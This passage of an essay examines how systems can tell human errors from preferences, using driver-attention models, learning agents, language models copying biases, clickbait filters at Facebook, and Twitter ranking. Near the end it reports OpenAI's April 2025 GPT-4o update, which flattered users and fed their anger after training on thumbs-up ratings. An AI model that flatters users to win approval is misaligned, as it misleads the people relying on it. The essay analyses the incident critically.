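Some researchers assume the preferences and infer the errors, as economists did with the tennis players. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, did this for inattentive drivers. In their model, a driver plans as if the only things present were those she attends to. She chooses what to attend to by weighing how useful each thing is against the effort of keeping it in mind, but habit also affects her choice. For example, a driver from southern California may tend to overlook ice.

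They first simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. They gave the program the reward function, which was 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a cone and −100 for hitting a parked car. From 125 trips per driver, the program estimated how strongly each driver tended to notice or ignore each kind of object. It did well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large, even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually noticed them, and their driving rarely showed the tendency.

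The researchers also checked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain inattention as a preference. They took a driver who ignored ice and let the method give her a bonus for driving on it. The resulting imitation fitted poorly. It sometimes failed to reach the goal, and it mostly used one patch of ice, whereas the driver used two about equally. This apparent evidence of a bias in her behaviour depends on how few reward functions the method could try. A separate bonus for each square would have let it imitate her more closely.

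Finally, Banerjee and colleagues tested the program in a realistic driving simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. For 215 simulated drivers, the program recovered three habits of attention from the equivalent of only 12 minutes of driving per driver. But the simulated drivers followed the same theory of attention that the program assumed, and the researchers had not yet tested the program on human driving.

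### People who are still learning what they like

A weaker assumption is that people improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers. An observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

Suppose first that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average regret shrinks towards zero. The observer can then simply assume that she wants whatever she chose last. If her total regret after T choices is at most f(T), and each choice is worth between 0 and 1, this rule loses at most 1 + f(T). With 10,000 choices and a total regret of 100, the loss is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

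If a viewer always watches thrillers, the observer learns nothing else for certain. She may dislike all other films or enjoy all films equally, and no method can determine which. A service that runs out of thrillers would have no basis for choosing what to offer her next.

The position improves if she is noisily rational and her estimates of her own enjoyment become accurate over time. She then keeps choosing lesser options now and again, and how often she does so shows how much she likes them. The observer counts her choices and takes logarithms:

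R(thriller) − R(comedy) = (1/β) × ln(share of thrillers ÷ share of comedies),

where β is higher the less random her choices are. If she watches thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30%, and β is 1, she likes thrillers more by ln 2, or about 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error of this method shrinks as the choices accumulate. Whether an observer can also match her choice probabilities closely, by a stricter measure, remains a conjecture.

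A person's errors can help an observer infer what the person values, if the observer knows what kind of errors they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person stays away from a hole whatever the rewards near it, so their behavior doesn't show which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

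The lured user differs from both kinds of learner because she clicks on the thousandth piece of clickbait as readily as on the first. Her regret never shrinks, and an observer who assumed that she was improving would wrongly conclude that she wanted clickbait.

### Psychology papers and language models

Armstrong proposed, in a research agenda posted in June 2019, starting instead with the comparisons people make in their heads, such as when they imagine two outcomes and think one is worse. He would treat these comparisons as fragments of preference, combine them into one utility function, and settle conflicts using people's preferences about their own preferences.

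In a July 2020 talk, Armstrong said he hoped that a few assumptions would "unlock" the text of psychology research. The idea is attractive because psychologists have described many human errors and explained why they consider them errors. Language models have since learned from a huge amount of such text, which raises the question of whether they distinguish people's errors from their preferences.

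Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, of exactly equal value. In the first experiment, they told the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which shows a taste for Tenits. The models then favoured whichever currency people favoured, by 0.61 standard deviations, though less so when this cost them money. In the second experiment, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who wants more money would do the same, so the choice reveals no taste for Tenits, but the models again favoured the currency that people had chosen. However, the prompt may have misled the models, because it also said of the currencies that people "tend to treat them differently", which a human reader might well have taken as a hint too.

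Their last experiment, on loss aversion (the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains), comes closer to Armstrong's hope. The researchers showed the models one of three research papers that disagree about how strong this tendency is, then offered them coin-toss bets with a possible win of $6. One paper estimated that people weigh a loss 1.96 times as heavily as a gain, which means they would risk only about $3 on such a bet. Another estimated 1.07, which means they would risk about $5.60. The models showed more loss aversion in their own bets when the paper reported more of it, so they copied the behaviour even though all three papers treat it as a bias.

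This doesn't show that the models couldn't tell the bias from a preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih instructed them to answer using only the information in the paper, which a model could reasonably take as a request to bet like the people in it. They also measured how the models bet, and a model that bets like a biased person might label that person biased if asked. A more direct test would be to have a model predict which choices a person would want to take back, and then check the prediction by asking the person.

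Language models used to judge people's errors also make errors themselves. *CogBias* (2026) found biases in all three of the language models it covers. In one group of tests, the models picked the first option 77–79% of the time. Prompts designed to reduce bias made this much less common, but also made the models slightly less accurate on tests of judgement. If a company asked such a model whether a reader had wanted an article or had fallen for its headline, the answer might depend on which possibility the company listed first.

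This evidence suggests that language models get their assumptions from human text. Human text contains many of the assumptions that programmers and users share, so this isn't a fault in itself. But it also records people acting on their biases, often without comment, and a psychology paper contains both a description of the behaviour and a judgment of it. A model that gives more weight to the judgment than to the behaviour is already using a normative assumption, which would have to be one of Armstrong's few normative assumptions.

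## What content feeds and chatbots show about the post's lessons

By the time Armstrong imagined a company building a clickbait filter, Facebook had been building one for five years. Its employees described the main versions publicly in 2014, 2016 and 2017. Armstrong's programmers combine engagement data with their own labels, whereas Facebook began with engagement data alone and added labels when that didn't work well enough.

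### How Facebook defined clickbait

Clickbait posts attracted many clicks, which led Facebook's feed to show them to more people. But in a survey that El-Arini and Tang (2014) describe in *News Feed FYI*, people 80% of the time preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook therefore added two signals to its ranking. A post ranked lower if people who clicked its link quickly returned to Facebook, or if it got few likes and comments relative to its clicks.

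Neither signal required anyone to label headlines, but both depend on an assumption about what readers wanted. A quick return counts as disappointment. Digiday, a media and advertising trade publication, objected that this might hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently. Someone who only wants a football score needs about five seconds. The rule can also fail in the other direction, since a reader lured into spending ten minutes on an article she regrets opening counts as satisfied. Facebook nevertheless extended the assumption in April 2016, announcing in *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* that it would predict how long each person would spend on an article and treat a long visit as a sign of interest.

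By August 2016, publishers were still relying on clickbait and users were still complaining. Facebook then turned to human labels, as Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) explain in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*. It categorised tens of thousands of headlines by two criteria: whether the headline withholds information needed to understand what the article is about, and whether it exaggerates in a misleading way. A Facebook team reviewed thousands of headlines and checked each other's work. A program then found phrases common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as a spam filter does, and Facebook moved links from sources that regularly posted clickbait down the feed. In May 2017, Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) reported in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that the company now judged the two criteria separately, had categorised hundreds of thousands of headlines, and could demote individual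 posts as well as whole sites.

Unlike Armstrong's definition, these criteria don't mention what the reader wants. Anyone can check whether a headline about a fall on the red carpet leaves out who fell. The normative assumption is now in the choice of criteria, since Facebook assumes that people would rather not see headlines that withhold information or exaggerate. The survey and the complaints supported this, although the survey also implies that, one time in five, people did not prefer the more informative headline.

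Identifying exaggeration takes more judgment, because a labeller has to guess what an ordinary reader would expect from the headline. Facebook's example is "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", which it calls misleading because apples are only bad for people who eat too many. The announcements don't give error rates or say how often the reviewers disagreed, so they can't show how good the company's assumptions were.

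### How far people agree about clickbait

Researchers have published such figures. Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter*, collected 38,517 tweets from 27 major news publishers and had five paid online workers rate each one as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting. They measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

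κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is how often two annotators of the same item agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree if they assigned the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa was 0.21 on the four-point scale and rose to 0.36 when the researchers merged the four ratings into "clickbait" and "not clickbait". If a quarter of the labels were "clickbait", roughly the share the group had found among such tweets, two people labelling at random would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. With a kappa of 0.36, two people would agree 0.625 + 0.36 × 0.375 = 76% of the time.

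In a pilot study with ten workers per tweet, an average of 8.5 voted with the majority on a yes-or-no question. But high raw agreement is easy to get when most tweets aren't clickbait. *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018) reports on a contest for clickbait detectors that used the same tweets. One entry caught only 1.2% of the clickbait but still classified 76.4% of all tweets correctly.

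Careless workers probably don't explain the low kappa, since the researchers rejected 35.9% of the submitted work and trained annotators had reached only 0.35 on an earlier, smaller collection. Some of the disagreement seems to come from real differences between readers. Potthast and colleagues point out that the same message may hardly affect one person but give another a strong urge to click. Potthast and Hagen say that whether a reader finds the baiting immoderate or deceptive is subjective. They tried to get around this by asking how heavily a tweet used clickbait techniques rather than whether it was clickbait.

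Workers in the pilot studies often labelled gossip as clickbait, so the researchers added a note telling them not to confuse clickbait with irrelevance. Some of those workers may have been applying something close to Armstrong's definition because they thought nobody really wants to read gossip. The note replaced their view with the researchers' own, but it looks like a routine clarification, which is how Armstrong expected normative assumptions to enter a system.

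Other collections have much higher agreement. Three annotators reached 0.65 on YouTube videos in *YTClickbait21K* (2026). In *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a collection of Spanish-language news tweets, three annotators reached 0.825, but two of them had written the paper, and all three had first labelled 100 items and discussed their differences. Two older collections of English headlines reached 0.79 and 0.84. Potthast and colleagues distrust these two figures because the headlines came from sources already sorted into clickbait and ordinary news, which left few borderline cases. Armstrong's programmers would raise their agreement in the same way when they set the murky posts aside.

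This is consistent with Armstrong's claim that humans are nearly the same compared with random agents, whose kappa would be around zero. But it gives less support to his conclusion that programmers may largely rely on their own assumptions. If two people disagree about one tweet in four, a single programmer's label is a poor guide to what a particular reader would say. An average of many people's labels is better, though it still overrules the minority. The disagreement can be explained without the theorem, since people also disagree about who counts as tall, which doesn't involve preferences.

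### Clickbait detectors on unfamiliar headlines

Armstrong also predicted in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* that a system built on such assumptions would behave badly on a new distribution. Clickbait detectors offer a modest test of this prediction. In *SciTechBaitRO*, Gînga and Uban (2024) trained a detector on Romanian science and technology headlines, then tested it on a general news collection labelled by other researchers. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged headlines that are clickbait with the share of all clickbait that the detector catches.

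The detector scored about 0.89 on new headlines from its own collection. On the other collection, its average F1 over the two classes was 0.87, while a model that the other researchers had trained on that collection scored 0.92. The detector's errors there were mostly false positives. Of the 507 headlines it flagged as clickbait, 118 weren't, according to the other collection's labels. If a feed had used it to demote posts, nearly a quarter of the demotions would have been mistakes.

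The headlines and the labellers both changed in this test, so either could have caused the drop. Gînga and Uban also tried the detector on 50 headlines about politics, sport and other subjects, which the original annotators had labelled by the original instructions, and it got 47 right. This suggests that changing the topic harms the detector's performance less than changing who decides what clickbait is. But the sample was very small, and some of the clickbait came from a website that had supplied training data, so the detector may have relied on that site's style. The original dataset's labels were also uncertain. When a second person labelled the 3,781 headlines on which ChatGPT had disagreed with the first annotator, the two people's kappa was only 0.365.

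Detectors of objective categories also have trouble with new material. Whether a machine wrote a text is a matter of fact, though mixed texts complicate it. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written Chinese, researchers trained a detector on one kind of text at a time and tested it on the others. Its accuracy averaged 78.2% on literature when trained on another kind of text, and 85.4% on the other kinds when trained on literature. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used labelled test samples to set the detector's threshold. So if a clickbait detector becomes less accurate on new material, that doesn't by itself show that what counts as clickbait depends on preferences.

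A better comparison would use the same annotators for headlines and short videos. If they agree about headlines but much less about videos, their shared assumptions don't fully cover the new cases. If they still agree about videos and only the detector fails, the detector needs more training data.

In *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021) ran four clickbait detectors on the same 371 headlines. Each detector had been 90–96% accurate on its own test, yet all four gave the same verdict on only 47% of the headlines. Two had learned from headlines that people had labelled one by one. The other two had learned from labels based on the source, so that everything from a publisher such as BuzzFeed counted as clickbait and everything from one such as the Wall Street Journal did not. Molina and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to such differences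 in assumptions and method. The two detectors trained on human labels agreed more often than any other pair, at 78%, but the two trained on source labels agreed on only 64%, so sharing a labelling method did not ensure close agreement. The test was also hard, because the researchers kept only headlines with features associated with clickbait, such as questions, lists or superlatives.

They also questioned whether people click more on clickbait, which is the behavioural half of Armstrong's definition. They showed 149 people eight headlines each, one plain and seven that each used a different clickbait feature. The plain headlines received 84 clicks on "read more", and each of the other seven kinds received between 55 and 77. Participants knew they were in a study and never saw the articles, so this may not reflect how they browse at home. Some of these features were associated with more engagement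 in data on real shares, comments and reactions. Still, the experiment suggests that detectors often learn to recognise a style of writing, and that this style is an unreliable sign of the gap between what people click on and what they want.

Facebook's history fits Armstrong's prediction that programmers will have to keep patching. Its filter relied first on reading time and then on labelled phrases. The company later split its criteria, and by the end of 2018 it had extended the filter to languages including Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. But publishers had a financial reason to evade each version, just as spammers do with spam filters, and the theorem adds little to that explanation for the constant patching.

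### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Ranking a feed by engagement relies on the assumption that people want what they click on, like and share. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this assumption against users' own judgements. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest for each user, along with the newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. They asked the users about both sets, including whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

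Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But they did not prefer the political tweets it chose, and they said its selection made them feel worse about their political opponents. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%.

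This is the kind of divergence that Armstrong told programmers to look out for. According to the theorem, Twitter could not have found it just by collecting more clicks. But like anyone who relies on a survey, the researchers had to assume that a considered answer is better evidence than a click, and some people may enjoy political fights and not want to admit it. Re-ranking the tweets by users' answers made the feed less angry and hostile, but it also risked showing people more of what they already agreed with. Whether that is an improvement is another normative question.

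Commercial incentives explain the failure at least as well. Twitter earned most of its money from advertising, so it had a reason to maximise engagement even if it had known exactly what its users wanted. A company of its size could easily have afforded a survey like this one.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users can give an answer, a signal that looks closer to a considered judgement. On 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT for most users at the time, and the chatbot began to flatter people, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

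In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was its best explanation, and it did not claim that the thumbs data alone had caused the problem.

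Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI released it on the basis of these results and later called this the wrong decision. None of the evaluations it used to decide whether to release a model tested for flattery.

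The theorem explains part of this. A thumbs-up may mean that an answer helped, or only that it was pleasant to read. OpenAI needed an assumption from outside the ratings to treat one kind of approval as a mistake, and its testers had supplied one. Most people seem to share that assumption, since users complained once the flattery became obvious. Programmers could therefore have relied on common human judgement here, much as Armstrong recommended.

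Ordinary engineering and business reasons explain the rest. OpenAI hadn't tested for flattery, although it was a known fault and someone who had never heard of the theorem could have recommended the test. It also gave too much weight to immediate reactions, and a company that competes for users has reason to favor a model they rate highly.

OpenAI has since written down a normative assumption, in Armstrong's sense, about which signals to trust. Its Model Spec publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company wrote that its models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. The assumption is sensible for most purposes, and users can dispute it because it is public. But "ordinarily" leaves the exceptions to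 the model's judgement. If a user asks for blunt criticism of her business plan and then gives the criticism a thumbs-down, the model should ordinarily give her request more weight than her rating. If she asks only for praise and is about to put her savings into the plan, the model has to decide whether to make an exception.
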